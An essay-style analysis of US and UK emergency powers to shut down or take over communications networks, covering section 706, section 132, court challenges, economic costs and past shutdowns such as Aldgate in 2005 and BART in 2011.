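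A data centre is a harder case. Its routers and cables probably qualify, and a building where networks exchange traffic looks like a modern telephone exchange. But a server that stores medical records or trains an AI model is mostly not transmitting anything, and it is hard to describe its calculations as "incidental" to transmission. The president would have a stronger case for cutting the building's connections than for turning off its computers.

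In 2013, Opderbeck linked the question to a dispute over network neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not interfere with the content their customers use. Many people who wanted the FCC to enforce this principle also feared a presidential "kill switch" for the internet. Opderbeck warned that these positions might conflict, because if the FCC had more authority over the internet, section 706 might give the president more authority over it in an emergency.

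How far this holds depends on which part of section 706 the president uses. His power to suspend FCC rules has little effect if the FCC has no relevant rules. The power to close a facility does not refer to those rules, and Opderbeck treats the two powers separately. In January 2025 a federal appeals court rejected the FCC's latest network neutrality rules, holding that broadband is an "information service" and not a telecommunications service. That weakens the argument based on FCC authority, but an internet provider's cables can still be facilities for wire communication.

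Officials and security experts took the broader view in 2010, during debate over a Senate cybersecurity bill. Philip Reitinger of the Department of Homeland Security testified that section 706 allowed the president to take "extraordinary measures" against cyber threats, according to *Not Like an Egyptian*. Alan Paller, research director of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, argued in Route Fifty's *President has had 'kill switch' for communications since 1934* (2010) that the president already had the power critics feared the bill would create.

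The Senate homeland security committee agreed that the president could take over wire communications and shut down a network. It was less sure that he could take milder steps, such as blocking one piece of malicious traffic or giving orders to an electricity company whose own network was under attack. The committee's view is not neutral evidence, because if the president already had a broad power, the bill's supporters could present the bill as a limit on it.

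The committee may also have underestimated the milder options. Fahy's 1941 opinion interpreted the power to "control" a radio station as including the power to stop individual messages, and Congress used the same word for wire facilities a few months later. A president could argue that a government department that controls a network may filter its traffic without closing it. This argument wouldn't apply to the electricity company unless the relevant part of its network counted as a facility for wire communication.

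Laura West, writing for a national security law journal, rejects the "rather hasty conclusion" that section 706 lets the president shut down the internet. She considers existing law "wholly inadequate" for isolating computers or parts of the internet during a massive cyber attack. Her objection is strongest for computers, because an infected laptop or office server is not obviously a wire facility. Ordering an entire provider offline to isolate one machine would also cut off many people whose computers weren't infected.

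A president would also have to satisfy the condition for wires. *Not Like an Egyptian* suggests that this would be easy, because the president himself proclaims the threat of war and the Pentagon declared in 2011 that a cyber attack could be an act of war. The note adds that courts are most deferential when a president acts with authority from Congress, as Justice Robert Jackson explained in a 1952 case about President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. This argument is sound if the section covers the facility in question, but it cannot establish that the section does, because a president has authority from Congress only over what Congress included.

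Jackson's reasoning also makes Fahy's claim about cables less useful to a president today. In June 1941 Congress had not legislated on emergency control of cables, but since 1942 it has allowed the president to close wire facilities under a specific condition. A president who ignored that condition and relied on the Constitution alone would be acting against the apparent will of Congress, and Jackson thought presidential power was weakest in that situation.

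The dispute over wires matters less for mobile phones. A phone mast is a radio station, so subsection (c) probably covers it, and any proclaimed national emergency would be enough to use that subsection. The president might be able to cut off most mobile phones without proclaiming a threat of war, even though he could not shut down the fibre-optic cables connecting the masts.

The text supports the view that section 706 covers internet providers' lines and routers, but it gives much weaker support for closing data centres or individual computers. The section also doesn't give the president a single switch for turning off the internet. *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, a summary by Rep. Eshoo's office of a bill to limit the power, acknowledges that nobody can simply shut down a decentralised network. But it warns that a president could order internet providers to stop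 operating, which would have much the same effect for their customers.

### Attempts to repeal or narrow the section

Members of Congress from both parties have tried to change the section since 2020. That September, the Republican senator Rand Paul and the Democrats Ron Wyden and Gary Peters introduced the *Unplug the Internet Kill Switch Act of 2020*. It would have repealed subsections (c) to (g), ending the president's powers under the section to close or take over radio and wire facilities, but kept the wartime priority power and the penalties.

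Representatives Anna Eshoo, a Democrat, and Morgan Griffith, a Republican, proposed limits instead of repeal. They introduced their bill in October 2020, amid concern about the Trump administration's attacks on social media companies (Eggerton, 2020). Under the bill, the president could have acted only against an imminent and specific threat to life or national security, and only by the least restrictive means. He would have had to notify congressional leaders within 12 hours. His order would have lapsed 48 hours after the notice unless three-fifths of each house approved it, including at least a quarter of the minority party's members.

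Under that bill, an order could normally have lasted no more than 60 hours without Congress's approval, though congressional leaders could have agreed to extend the deadline. The bill would also have closed the gap in compensation. According to a section-by-section summary from Rep. Eshoo's office, both providers and their customers could have claimed for losses, and the FCC would have had 180 days to decide how to calculate them. Compensation for a national shutdown could have been enormous, which might have deterred a president from ordering one.

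Repeal got further in 2024 as part of the REPUBLIC Act, a wider bill that would have required Congress to approve presidential emergency declarations. *Senate Report 118-316* lists the repeal of sections of the Communications Act among the bill's provisions. Americans for Prosperity's *ICYMI* records a 13–1 committee vote for a Senate emergency-powers bill, apparently this one. In September 2025, Democrats on the House Budget Committee included a section on the same war powers in their *Congressional Power of the Purse Act*. None of these bills has become law.

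Conaty seems to have missed some of this. In April 2025, an interviewer for GBH's *How a century old law could be used to assert presidential control* asked him about reform, and he was not aware of anyone else pressing for it. He is right that the issue gets little public attention, but the committee vote suggests that strong opposition to the idea is not the obstacle.

### Warnings of abuse in 2025 and 2026

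Conaty is mainly worried about the priority power in subsection (a), which the 2020 repeal bill would have left in place. He argues that a president could use it to slow down particular news sites or make social networks harder to reach, while other traffic moved normally. An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law similarly argues that this power could be more harmful than an outright shutdown. Selective slowdowns would also be harder for the public to notice. But the text allows the president to favour essential defence messages, and slowing a newspaper's website for its own sake would be hard to justify on that basis.

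He also wants Congress to define "war", set time limits and give the courts a clear role. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) makes the same complaint about definitions and describes the president's authority as having "zero Congressional oversight". This is slightly overstated, because Congress can pass a law ending a national emergency, although the president could veto it. In October 2025, Goitein listed the power to shut down or take over communications facilities among the emergency powers with "alarming potential for abuse".

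In November 2026 David Frum, a writer at The Atlantic and former speechwriter for George W. Bush, warned on a podcast that President Trump "could take over the internet". Raw Story's *Trump sitting on emergency powers to 'take over the internet'* (2026) reports the remark but does not identify the law he meant. Frum gave the example of a president taking over radio stations in a hurricane to tell people where to find safety. Subsection (c) would allow that, but a hurricane would not be legal grounds for taking over the wired internet.

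A more specific warning came earlier that year, after Trump's speech on "election integrity". Three networks refused the White House's request to carry it live, two others cut away before the end, and Trump responded by threatening broadcasters' licences. *Trump's Struggles With the Networks Over his 'Election Integrity' Speech*, an article in the presidential power newsletter Executive Functions, called the emergency closure of stations "the most dangerous route he could consider". It also set out two arguments broadcasters could make in court.

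One argument for reading the power narrowly is that Congress was concerned with signals that enemy aircraft or missiles could use for navigation, not with news coverage. The history of the 1951 amendment supports this argument better than the text does. Before 1951 the president could already close "any" radio station in an emergency, and the amendment seems to have added navigational devices to that power rather than restricted it to them. Large broadcasting stations can also help aircraft navigate, which is why CONELRAD would have silenced so many of them.

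The other argument relies on the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court expects clear authorisation from Congress before the executive takes action of great economic or political significance. The government would answer that Congress has already clearly permitted the closure of any radio station. Broadcasters would do better to argue that a dispute over election coverage is not the kind of emergency Congress meant, and that closing their stations has nothing to do with national security or defence.

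## Legal, financial and practical obstacles to an order

Explanations of why governments leave these powers alone usually point to obstacles. Harding's 2011 article contains most of them. Ministers could act only in an emergency, the courts and the Human Rights Act would restrain them, compensation would be ruinous, and the British internet had too many parts to switch off. As an argument, it has four premises:

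1. The trigger is hard to meet.
2. Courts would overturn an order.
3. Compensation and economic loss would make an order too expensive.
4. Nobody could carry out an order quickly or completely.

Any one of these obstacles could deter a government by itself, but the strength of each depends on the order. Shutting down every network in the country is very different from suspending one mobile operator for a night, and most commentary is only about national shutdowns.

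### Whether the trigger is hard to meet

The wording of the statutes gives the first premise little support. In Britain, "any" threat to public safety can be enough, and the American power over radio stations applies in any national emergency the president proclaims. Only the American power over wires has a demanding condition, a threat of war, and the president decides whether one exists. Section 706 defines neither "war" nor "national emergency". In the speech reported by Next TV, Rosenworcel, the former FCC chair, said a president who wanted to shut down the internet would need only an opinion from his attorney general that section 706 allowed it.

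Recent practice also suggests that the trigger is easy to meet. In May 2019 President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign technology in American communications networks, and he renewed it a year later. In August 2020 he relied on it to ban WeChat, a Chinese messaging and payment app. The users who sued over the ban did not dispute the declaration, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2020). An emergency about communications was thus already in force, and it was arguably enough for closing radio stations too. (Section 706 asks for a proclamation and Trump had used an executive order, but he could have fixed that with another signature.)

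The British Act came soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Out-Law's *Social network shutdowns during times of disorder not justified, MPs say* quotes a technology lawyer, Danvers Baillieu, who inferred from that timing that ministers should use section 132 "sparingly". That may be good advice, but the section does not require it. The first premise is false, except for American wire communications in peacetime.

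### Proportionality in the British courts

The Human Rights Act 1998 makes it unlawful for ministers and Ofcom to breach the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 10 of the Convention protects the freedom to receive and impart information, which a network suspension restricts. Such a restriction is lawful only if it has a basis in law, pursues one of the aims listed in Article 10, and is proportionate. Section 132 provides the legal basis, and its grounds (national security, public safety and public health) are all among the listed aims, so a challenge would depend on whether the suspension was proportionate.

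British judges ask four questions to decide whether a measure is proportionate. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right? Does the measure serve that aim? Could the government have used a less intrusive measure without giving up too much of the aim? Do the benefits outweigh the harm to the people affected?

The UK's highest court set out these questions in 2013, in a case about a Treasury direction that had shut an Iranian bank, Bank Mellat, out of the British financial market. It quashed the direction, partly because the Treasury could not justify singling out one bank. British judges will therefore sometimes overturn a security order against a company. But this ruling came more than three and a half years after the Treasury gave the direction in October 2009.

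If a suspension were challenged in court, the government would probably have the most trouble showing that a less intrusive measure would not have worked. A court would probably accept the suspension of one operator whose engineers could not remove intruders from its network. It would probably reject a national shutdown meant to hamper rioters, because tens of millions of people who had nothing to do with the riots would lose phone service.

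### The gateway case

No court is known to have ruled on section 132. The best-documented test of a related power concerns a direction on mobile gateways that the government gave Ofcom in September 2017 under section 5 of the same Act.

A gateway is a device containing SIM cards that passes calls from landlines to a mobile network, where they are cheaper. The mobile network records only the number and location of the SIM card in the gateway, so investigators can't tell from its records who made the call. Commercial gateways that served several customers at once needed a licence. In July 2017 Ofcom announced that it would lift this requirement. It was satisfied that the gateways met the conditions in the Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006, which mostly concern interference and service quality. When those conditions are met, the Act says that Ofcom "must" grant an exemption. On 25 September the security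 minister, acting for the home secretary, directed Ofcom not to grant it.

VIP Communications, a former gateway company, asked the High Court to quash the direction. VIP had been in liquidation since 2010, and the UK Supreme Court remarked in *R (VIP Communications Ltd) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2023) that it was unclear why such a company was suing. VIP accepted that the security concerns were serious but argued that section 5, which requires Ofcom to carry out its functions in accordance with ministers' directions, did not let a minister order Ofcom to ignore a statutory duty.

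The High Court agreed in 2019 and quashed the direction, and the Court of Appeal upheld that ruling in November 2020. Cochrane (2020), in *The Secretary of State's power to issue directions to Ofcom*, sets out the appeal judges' reasoning. They held that a power to give directions does not extend to overriding a statutory duty unless Parliament clearly says so, and that an instruction about how to "carry out" a function cannot be an instruction not to carry it out. They also thought the minister had an alternative, which was to let Ofcom grant the exemption on condition that gateways passed on the caller's details. (DCMS's report to Parliament the following July listed the direction without mentioning that two courts had found it unlawful.)

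On 8 March 2023 the Supreme Court reversed both rulings and upheld the direction. Lord Richards, writing for all five justices, found that the general rule behind the Court of Appeal's decision did not exist. Parliament had left national security to ministers because a regulator is not equipped to judge it. He found it implausible that Ofcom would have to refuse an exemption that was likely to harm regional cohesion but grant one that harmed national security.

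The final outcome of the case counts against the second premise, although in 2020 the case seemed to support it strongly. Ministers cannot use section 5 to suspend a provider, but the case still gives some indication of how judges would approach section 132. The argument that won in the lower courts would not work against section 132, which states what the minister may order and requires Ofcom to comply. The UK Supreme Court answered worries about the breadth of section 5 by noting that ministers must use it in a "reasonable and proportionate way", and the same presumably applies to section 132. But the court declined to judge whether a conditional exemption would have been safe enough, because VIP had not argued the point and the justices did not think it was the courts' job to decide it.

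The comparison has an important weakness because a suspension would involve fundamental rights and the gateway case did not. Judges would therefore examine a suspension more closely.

The litigation ended almost five and a half years after the minister gave the direction. A judge can make an interim order much sooner, but might hesitate to order a network restored while a minister is warning of immediate danger.

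### Prior restraint and the American courts

American courts have blocked communications bans within weeks. The argument against a shutdown usually starts from the doctrine of prior restraint. A prior restraint forbids speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards, and courts presume it unconstitutional. A network shutdown looks like an extreme case. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, argued in its *Wireless Shutdown Comments* to the FCC that people engage in protected speech practically every time they use a mobile phone.

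According to Justia's *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint*, an injunction counts as a prior restraint only if it is based on the content of the speech. A shutdown silences everyone regardless of what they are saying, so the doctrine may not cover it. According to a post on a Harvard Law School website, even the 2011 phone shutdown by BART, the San Francisco area's rail operator, was a poor example of a prior restraint.

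Courts would be more likely to apply intermediate scrutiny, the usual test for restrictions that do not target a particular message. The government must show an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not restrict substantially more speech than necessary. Limits on the time, place or manner of speech must also leave people other good ways to communicate. A national shutdown would have particular trouble meeting this requirement because it would also close most of the alternatives.

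A judge can block a ban quickly. In September 2020 Laurel Beeler, a magistrate judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, blocked the US ban on WeChat hours before it was due to start. She accepted evidence that many of the app's 19 million regular users in the United States had no practical substitute. One plaintiff ran a mental-health charity with more than 400 clients, most of them elderly or with little English, who relied on WeChat to contact the charity.

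Beeler found the plaintiffs had sufficiently shown that the restrictions were "the equivalent of censorship of speech or a prior restraint on it", as quoted in Goldman's *WeChat Executive Order Enjoined Because (Of Course) It's Unconstitutional*. She considered the government's security interest significant but its evidence "scant", according to WGBH's *Federal Judge Blocks Trump Administration's U.S. WeChat Ban* (2020). Her ruling was provisional. It required only "serious questions" about the ban's legality, along with greater hardship for the users than for the government.

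Other federal courts stopped a similar ban on TikTok that year, holding instead that the economic sanctions law Trump relied on did not authorise it.

The government did better once Congress had legislated. In 2024 Congress banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (January 2025), although the app had more than 170 million American users. The Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied. It treated the law as content neutral because the law was aimed at a foreign adversary's control of the app, as the law firm Dorsey explains in *The Supreme Court of the United States issued one decision today*. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, a less rigorous standard than TikTok wanted, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows TikTok ban to go into effect*.

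Section 706 expressly allows the president to close radio stations, so the objection that defeated the first TikTok ban, in 2020, would be much weaker against an order under that section. But a president acting in a hurry would have to supply his own evidence, as the president did for the WeChat ban in 2020. When defending the 2024 TikTok law, the government could point to findings by Congress and to years of failed negotiations with the company.

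The second premise is therefore partly right. Courts in both countries would probably overturn a long national shutdown, or one meant to stop a protest, but they would probably uphold an order against one compromised operator if it was supported by good evidence. They would rarely act in time to stop a shutdown that lasted a few hours.

### The cost of one day

Compensation is a weak deterrent, because neither statute requires the government to pay for simply closing a network. The wider economic loss is a better argument against an order.

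The most convenient published model is Deloitte's *The economic impact of disruptions to Internet connectivity* (2016), which Facebook commissioned. It estimates that a total shutdown costs a highly connected country $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people. In its example of a country roughly like Britain, with 60 million people and a GDP of $45,000 per head, one day costs $141 million, or 1.9% of that day's output.

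Britain now has about 69 million people, so the per-person rate gives $163 million a day. Applying the 1.9% to one day's share of Britain's 2024 GDP, which was about $3.6 trillion, gives $190 million. The same two methods give about $800 million and $1.5 billion a day for the United States.

These estimates are rough. Deloitte based its model on studies of the internet's long-term effect on economic growth, and it warns that the results may be too high for a very short shutdown. People can postpone many purchases until the next day. But the estimates could also be too low today, because the model dates from 2016 and far more shops, offices and hospitals now stop working when their connection fails.

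*Net Loss* (Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem, 2024) gives a much higher estimate, based on data from 92 countries. It finds that each extra day of a shutdown costs $86.58 per person, which for Britain would be about $6 billion, or 60% of a day's output. This is hard to accept as the direct cost of one day. GDP per head averaged about $7,500 a year, or $21 a day, in the paper's observations with a shutdown, so the estimate implies that losing the internet for a day destroys more than four days' output.

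Their estimate may include lasting damage to the economy, or the effects of the unrest that often surrounds a shutdown. The researchers tried to isolate the effect of shutdowns by predicting them from elections and from experts' ratings of each government's ability to impose one. This works only if neither elections nor that ability affects the economy in other ways, which is doubtful because governments with tight control of their networks may also run their economies differently.

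If Deloitte's estimate is ten times too low, a day's shutdown would cost Britain about 19% of that day's output. British output fell by about a fifth in April 2020, when ministers had closed much of the economy to slow the pandemic, and they kept many restrictions for weeks. A loss on this scale would rule out a shutdown over a minor threat, but ministers have accepted comparable losses when they thought the danger was great enough.

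### When an order is worth its cost

Whether an order is too expensive depends on what it prevents. Let *p* be the probability that the harm happens without an order, *H* the size of the harm, *s* the share of it that the order would prevent, and *C* the cost of the order. Without an order, the expected loss is *pH*. With one, it is *pH*(1 − *s*) + *C*. The order leaves the country better off only if the second figure is smaller, which simplifies to:

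*p* × *H* × *s* > *C*

The following examples use invented numbers and assume that a one-day national shutdown costs $200 million.

| Threat | Probability | Harm | Share prevented | Expected saving | Worth $200m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack on the power grid, specific warning | 20% | $10bn | 50% | $1bn | Yes |
| The same attack, vague warning | 2% | $10bn | 50% | $100m | No |
| Another night of riots | 90% | $300m | 20% | $54m | No |

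The riots in this example are almost certain, but they justify the order least because their damage is limited and a shutdown prevents little of it. A shutdown can even increase the damage. Out-Law reported that the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee concluded after the 2011 riots that switching off social media would be "actively unhelpful", partly because the police were using it too.

A national shutdown that passes this test can still be the wrong choice if a narrower measure would prevent nearly as much harm at a lower cost. Suppose the grid attackers are using one mobile operator with eight million customers. By Deloitte's rate, suspending it for a day would cost about $20 million. If that prevented 45% of the harm, the expected saving would be $900 million. The national shutdown would prevent another 5%, worth $100 million, but would cost another $180 million.

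Slowing the network also costs much less than closing it. Deloitte estimates that halving connection speeds costs 0.15% of daily GDP, less than a tenth of the cost of a shutdown in its example of a country the size of Britain. The third premise therefore holds for most national shutdowns but is much weaker for small ones.

A minister would also have to account for deaths, which these examples leave out, and would rarely know *p* to within a factor of ten. In the grid example, that uncertainty alone could change the answer.

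### Switching off a whole country

In 2011 Harding counted more than 3,000 internet providers in Britain and at least ten undersea cables. The London Internet Exchange, where networks hand traffic to each other, carried about 80% of British traffic. Harding reported that if the government closed the main exchanges, T-Mobile could send its traffic through Germany and O2 through Spain. Claire Sellick, who ran a security conference, told him that a shutdown "would only be partially effective".

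Some of this is out of date. T-Mobile's British network is now part of EE, which BT owns, and mergers have left three companies running national mobile networks. The dial-up services that Harding expected to survive a shutdown have almost disappeared. These changes may make a shutdown easier, but closing an exchange would probably achieve less than it would have in 2011, because large websites now often connect directly to internet providers or store copies of their content inside providers' networks.

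Rerouting traffic would not defeat every shutdown order. Sending traffic through Germany gets around a closed exchange in London, but it does not help if Ofcom has suspended a mobile operator, because customers still need that operator's masts. A government could cut off most of the population with perhaps a dozen directions to the three mobile networks and the largest broadband companies. Thousands of small providers would keep some people connected, so the shutdown would be incomplete.

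How complete a shutdown must be depends on its purpose. A government can stop a crowd from organising by disconnecting most people. To stop a skilled attacker, it may need to close every route, including private lines and satellite links, and even that will not remove software the attacker has already installed.

Workarounds also seem less effective than they did after the Egyptian shutdown of 2011, when activists set up modem connections over telephone lines. Broadband Breakfast's *Internet Shutdowns Becoming Routine for Authoritarian Regimes, Panel Says* (2026) reports that governments now target mobile data, text messages and individual platforms together, and that satellite links and virtual private networks are costly and inadequate. But this evidence comes mainly from governments with practice at shutdowns, which Britain lacks.

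Tagat and colleagues found that a previous shutdown was the strongest predictor of another, raising its likelihood by 21 percentage points. Countries whose traffic depends heavily on a few central networks accounted for this link. This fits the idea that a shutdown is easier to order where the network has few control points and officials have ordered one before. It could also mean that the same governments keep facing the same unrest.

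There is no known rehearsal of section 132, so Ofcom and the operators might have to work out the details during the emergency, including how to keep emergency calls working. British mobile phones can use another network to call 999 if their own goes down, but not if all three networks are down. The government's emergency alerts reach the public through the same masts. Many landline calls and most card payments now travel over broadband. When Egypt's last large internet provider, Noor, went offline a few days after the others, the country's stock exchange went offline too.

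Ofcom could exempt emergency calls and payments from a shutdown. But modern networks carry voice calls and other data through much of the same equipment, and engineers who had never separated them could easily cut off something essential by mistake. A shutdown with many exceptions would also be easier to evade.

Some companies might refuse to obey an order. Gradwell told Harding that if people were massing on the streets of London, many providers would be happy to ignore an order and contest the fine in court. A small internet company might do that, but a large operator depends on the government for spectrum and contracts, so it would be more likely to comply and complain afterwards.

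The fourth premise is right that a complete national shutdown would be very difficult, but a government could probably disconnect most people within a day, at considerable risk to emergency services.

These obstacles give ministers good reasons not to close every network in Britain, but they do not explain why no minister is known to have suspended even one operator. The legal threshold for such an order would be low, it would have a reasonable chance of surviving a court challenge, its cost would be modest, and Ofcom would have to notify only one company. Either no operator has ever posed the kind of danger that would justify an order, or ministers have had easier ways to get what they wanted.

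## What governments do instead

A minister who wants to cut off phones around one railway station has little use for section 132 if a police officer can simply ask the operator to do it. On this explanation, the strongest power stays unused because an easier substitute achieves enough of the same result. The explanation applies only where someone could otherwise have used the formal power, which is not true of every case that people cite.

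### The restriction around Aldgate

In 2005 Britain had a scheme called Access Overload Control (ACCOLC) that could close a mobile network to the public in a chosen area while keeping it open for emergency workers with specially enabled phones. Officials saw it as a last resort because it was expensive and could cause panic. Only the Gold Coordinating Group, the senior commanders who jointly run the response to a major incident, could decide to activate it.

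On 7 July 2005 bombs exploded on three underground trains and a bus in London. As people rang friends and family, O2 connected 11 million calls that day instead of its usual 7 million. Ambulance managers relied on mobile phones to reach their control room and often could not get through. The London Ambulance Service asked the Gold group to activate ACCOLC, which restricts a mobile network to specially enabled phones, around Aldgate station. The group refused because it feared a public panic and did not know whether the right people were carrying enabled phones. If ACCOLC had been activated, anyone without an enabled phone would have lost the patchy service they had.

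At noon the City of London Police asked O2 to do it anyway. O2 checked the request under the Cabinet Office's procedures, which did not include asking the Gold group. O2 then closed its network to the public in a one-kilometre area around the station until 4.45 pm. It estimated that several hundred thousand attempted calls, possibly more than a million, failed.

The London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the capital's mayor, pieced this together for a report in June 2006. When its members first asked whether anyone had activated ACCOLC, witnesses from the emergency services told them only about the refusal, and they found out about the closure later. Since a committee could question the people in charge without hearing of a closure that lasted almost five hours in central London, the lack of any record of a small section 132 order is weak evidence that none was made.

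James Hart, the City force's commissioner, said that the officer who made the request had not known about the Gold group's decision. He argued that the closure had helped by letting an inspector at the Royal London Hospital communicate again, the force's casualty bureau reach the scene, and press officers do their work. Sir Ian Blair, who ran the much larger Metropolitan Police, said the decision was not appropriate. The Assembly declined to judge whether the closure had been right operationally, but found that the City police had acted outside the command structure and said this should not happen again.

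The timing weakens Hart's case. Ambulance crews had cleared Aldgate of casualties within about an hour and 20 minutes, well before noon, so the closure came too late to help with the rescue there.

The London Assembly recommended that operators confirm future requests with the Gold group. The City police then removed what one of their chief superintendents called an ambiguity in their procedures. The Assembly's follow-up report, *7 July Review Committee* (2007), judged it "highly unlikely" that anyone would ever use ACCOLC over a large area, because the public relied so much on mobile phones and a closure would cause panic, cost money and be difficult to carry out.

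Aldgate is a good example of substitution. Section 132 would have let a minister restrict O2 in that area by arguing that public safety required it, but this would have taken two formal directions, whereas the police only had to make a request.

### New York's tunnels

The same bombings led to a much longer shutdown of mobile service in New York. On 7 July the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey cut power to the transmitters that carried mobile calls in the Holland and Lincoln tunnels. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) suspended mobile service in the Brooklyn-Battery and Queens-Midtown tunnels. Officials feared that bombers would use phones as detonators, as others had in Madrid and elsewhere.

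The MTA restored service after four days. The Port Authority took nearly two weeks, according to RCR Wireless' *Wireless service restored in all NYC tunnels*.

It is still unclear whose idea the closure was. CBS News' *Debate Over Disabling Cell Phones* reports that the MTA first said the police had asked for it, then blamed a miscommunication. The police denied asking. The Department of Homeland Security said the federal office responsible for emergency communications had made no recommendation. *Termination of Cellular Networks During Emergency Situations*, a later summary by NSTAC, a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, nevertheless attributes the decision to the federal government. The statements CBS collected are better evidence because they came from the agencies themselves within days of the closure.

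Drivers in the tunnels could not dial 911. Schneier (2005), in *Turning Cell Phones off in Tunnels*, called the closure "movie plot security", a defence against one imagined scenario. He pointed out that a bomber could use a kitchen timer instead, and that phones help defenders far more than attackers. Investigators in London already thought the bombs there had used timing devices. Howard Melamed, who ran a company that amplified phone signals, told CBS that terrorists would find another way but that there was no reason to make it easy for them. His argument might justify closing the tunnels' transmitters for a few hours after a specific warning, but it is a poor justification for twelve days without emergency calls.

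The president may have had the legal power to close these transmitters. They were radio equipment, and the national emergency that President Bush proclaimed after 11 September 2001 was still in force, so subsection (c) of section 706 arguably applied. But the tunnel authorities could turn off the electricity themselves, so they didn't need a presidential order.

### Standard Operating Procedure 303

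The tunnel authorities had warned neither the mobile carriers nor the public, and NSTAC wrote that this "created disorder for both Government and the private sector". The committee set up a task force that August. On its advice, the federal government approved Standard Operating Procedure 303, usually shortened to SOP 303, on 9 March 2006. NSTAC's summary describes the process roughly as follows:

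1. A state's homeland security adviser, someone the adviser has designated, or an official at the Department of Homeland Security's operations centre decides that mobile service should stop.
2. That person sends a request to the National Coordinating Center, the federal office that links the government with the telecommunications companies.
3. The Center authenticates the request and asks a series of questions to determine whether the shutdown is necessary.
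4. It notifies the carriers in the affected area, and they turn off service.
5. When the need has passed, the Center starts a similar process to restore service.

The procedure can apply to a single tunnel or bridge, or to "an entire metropolitan area". A state official could therefore start a process that shuts off mobile service throughout Chicago, without a proclamation by the president.

Carriers participate voluntarily, according to a case summary by the legal research site Midpage (2015). SOP 303 can replace section 706 only while they agree. If a carrier refused, the government would need a power to compel it, and section 706 is the obvious candidate. Knowing this may make carriers more willing to cooperate, though there is no public example of one refusing and then giving way.

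In a post about the Center for Democracy and Technology's (CDT) comments to the FCC, CDT lawyer Kevin Bankston (2012) objected that SOP 303 provides for no judicial review before or after a shutdown and gives the people who lose service no notice or chance to challenge it. They could still sue under the Constitution, but without knowing what test officials had applied.

The government fought to keep that test secret. EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, asked Homeland Security in July 2012 for the full text of SOP 303 and its list of questions. In August the department said it could not find the records. EPIC sued in February 2013, and the department then located the document but released only a heavily redacted copy.

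The case concerned an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act that lets an agency withhold law-enforcement records if releasing them could reasonably be expected to endanger the life or physical safety of "any individual". Homeland Security argued that someone who knew the procedure could impersonate an official, get past the checks and enable a bomb to go off. In November 2013 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the department had to identify the people at risk with some precision, which it had not done, and ordered it to release the document. The federal appeals court in Washington reversed him in February 2015. It held that the exemption requires no such precision and covers much, if not all, of SOP 303, as Justia's *Electronic Privacy Info. v. DHS* (2015) records.

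The appeals court sent the case back for Boasberg to decide whether the department could safely release any parts of the text. That July the department disclosed more of it, and in January 2016 the Supreme Court declined to hear EPIC's appeal.

The department's argument is convincing for telephone numbers, passwords and the exact wording of verification questions, but much less so for the standard that a shutdown must meet. Knowing that officials must expect a bomb, for example, would not help anyone pose as an official.

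No confirmed use of SOP 303 has come to light. Early reports that Homeland Security had used it after the April 2013 Boston Marathon bombing were false, according to VICE's *Homeland Security Must Disclose When It Can Shut Down Cell Phone Networks*.

### A shutdown by a transit agency

SOP 303 did not stop local bodies from acting alone. On 3 July 2011, a Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) police officer shot and killed Charles Hill, a homeless man, in San Francisco. A protest on 11 July disrupted several stations, but nobody was injured. When activists planned another for 11 August, BART turned off mobile service inside four stations for three hours. It could do this because it controlled the underground equipment, and it apparently did not go through SOP 303.

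According to Urgent Communications' *San Francisco ire*, BART told customers in a letter that the shutdown had prevented protesters from coordinating illegal activity on the platforms and had not affected anyone's right to protest lawfully in areas open to expression. The evening was quiet, but that is weak evidence for the first claim, because BART could not know what the protesters would otherwise have done. The second claim ignores the passengers who were not protesting and could not make a call.

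Civil-liberties groups asked the FCC to declare that local authorities may not turn off wireless networks. CDT's *Emergency Petition for Declaratory Ruling* also warned that other places might copy BART. In December BART adopted a policy that limited shutdowns to "extraordinary circumstances", such as a threat to detonate a bomb by phone. Next TV's *FCC to Provide Guidance on Cell Phone Service Interruptions* reports that the FCC's chairman, Julius Genachowski, praised the policy and promised national guidance that would set a "high bar".

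The inquiry opened on 1 March 2012. The FCC's *Commission Seeks Comment on Certain Wireless Service Interruptions* (2012) notes that about 70% of 911 calls already came from mobile phones. The FCC asked when a shutdown would be justified, who should be able to order one and who should review it. It also asked whether carriers could keep 911 calls working while blocking everything else, and whether officials should first have to consider less intrusive measures. However, it excluded from the inquiry the specifics of SOP 303, the national procedure that told officials how to decide on a shutdown.

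The comment period closed at the end of May 2012, and the promised guidance does not seem to have followed. California, however, passed a law in 2013 that generally requires officials to get a court order before a shutdown. The governor had vetoed a similar bill, introduced by a state senator in February 2012, that would have required a magistrate's order.

BART's shutdown was not much of a substitute for the presidential "kill switch", though the two are often discussed together. No president would have considered using an emergency power against a protest in four stations. If BART had not controlled the equipment, it would probably have put more police on the platforms.

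### Orders about equipment

Parliament has also created narrower powers over networks. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 lets a minister restrict how telecommunications companies use equipment and services from a supplier that the minister has designated as a security risk. The minister's order, called a designated vendor direction, can ban new purchases, limit where a company may use the equipment, or require the company to disable or remove it, while the company's network keeps running.

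The Act puts more conditions on these directions than section 132 puts on a suspension. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Memorandum concerning the Delegated Powers in the Telecommunications (Security) Bill*, the minister can give a direction only if he considers it necessary for national security and its requirements proportionate to its aim. He must consult the companies and the supplier where this is practicable and safe, and lay the direction before Parliament unless that would harm national security.

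The minister can fine a company for disobeying, without having to prosecute it. The maximum is 10% of the company's relevant turnover, or £100,000 a day if the breach continues. Unlike section 132, the Act also lets the minister forbid the company to reveal a direction's contents if disclosure would harm national security. The maximum fine for breaking that rule is £10 million.

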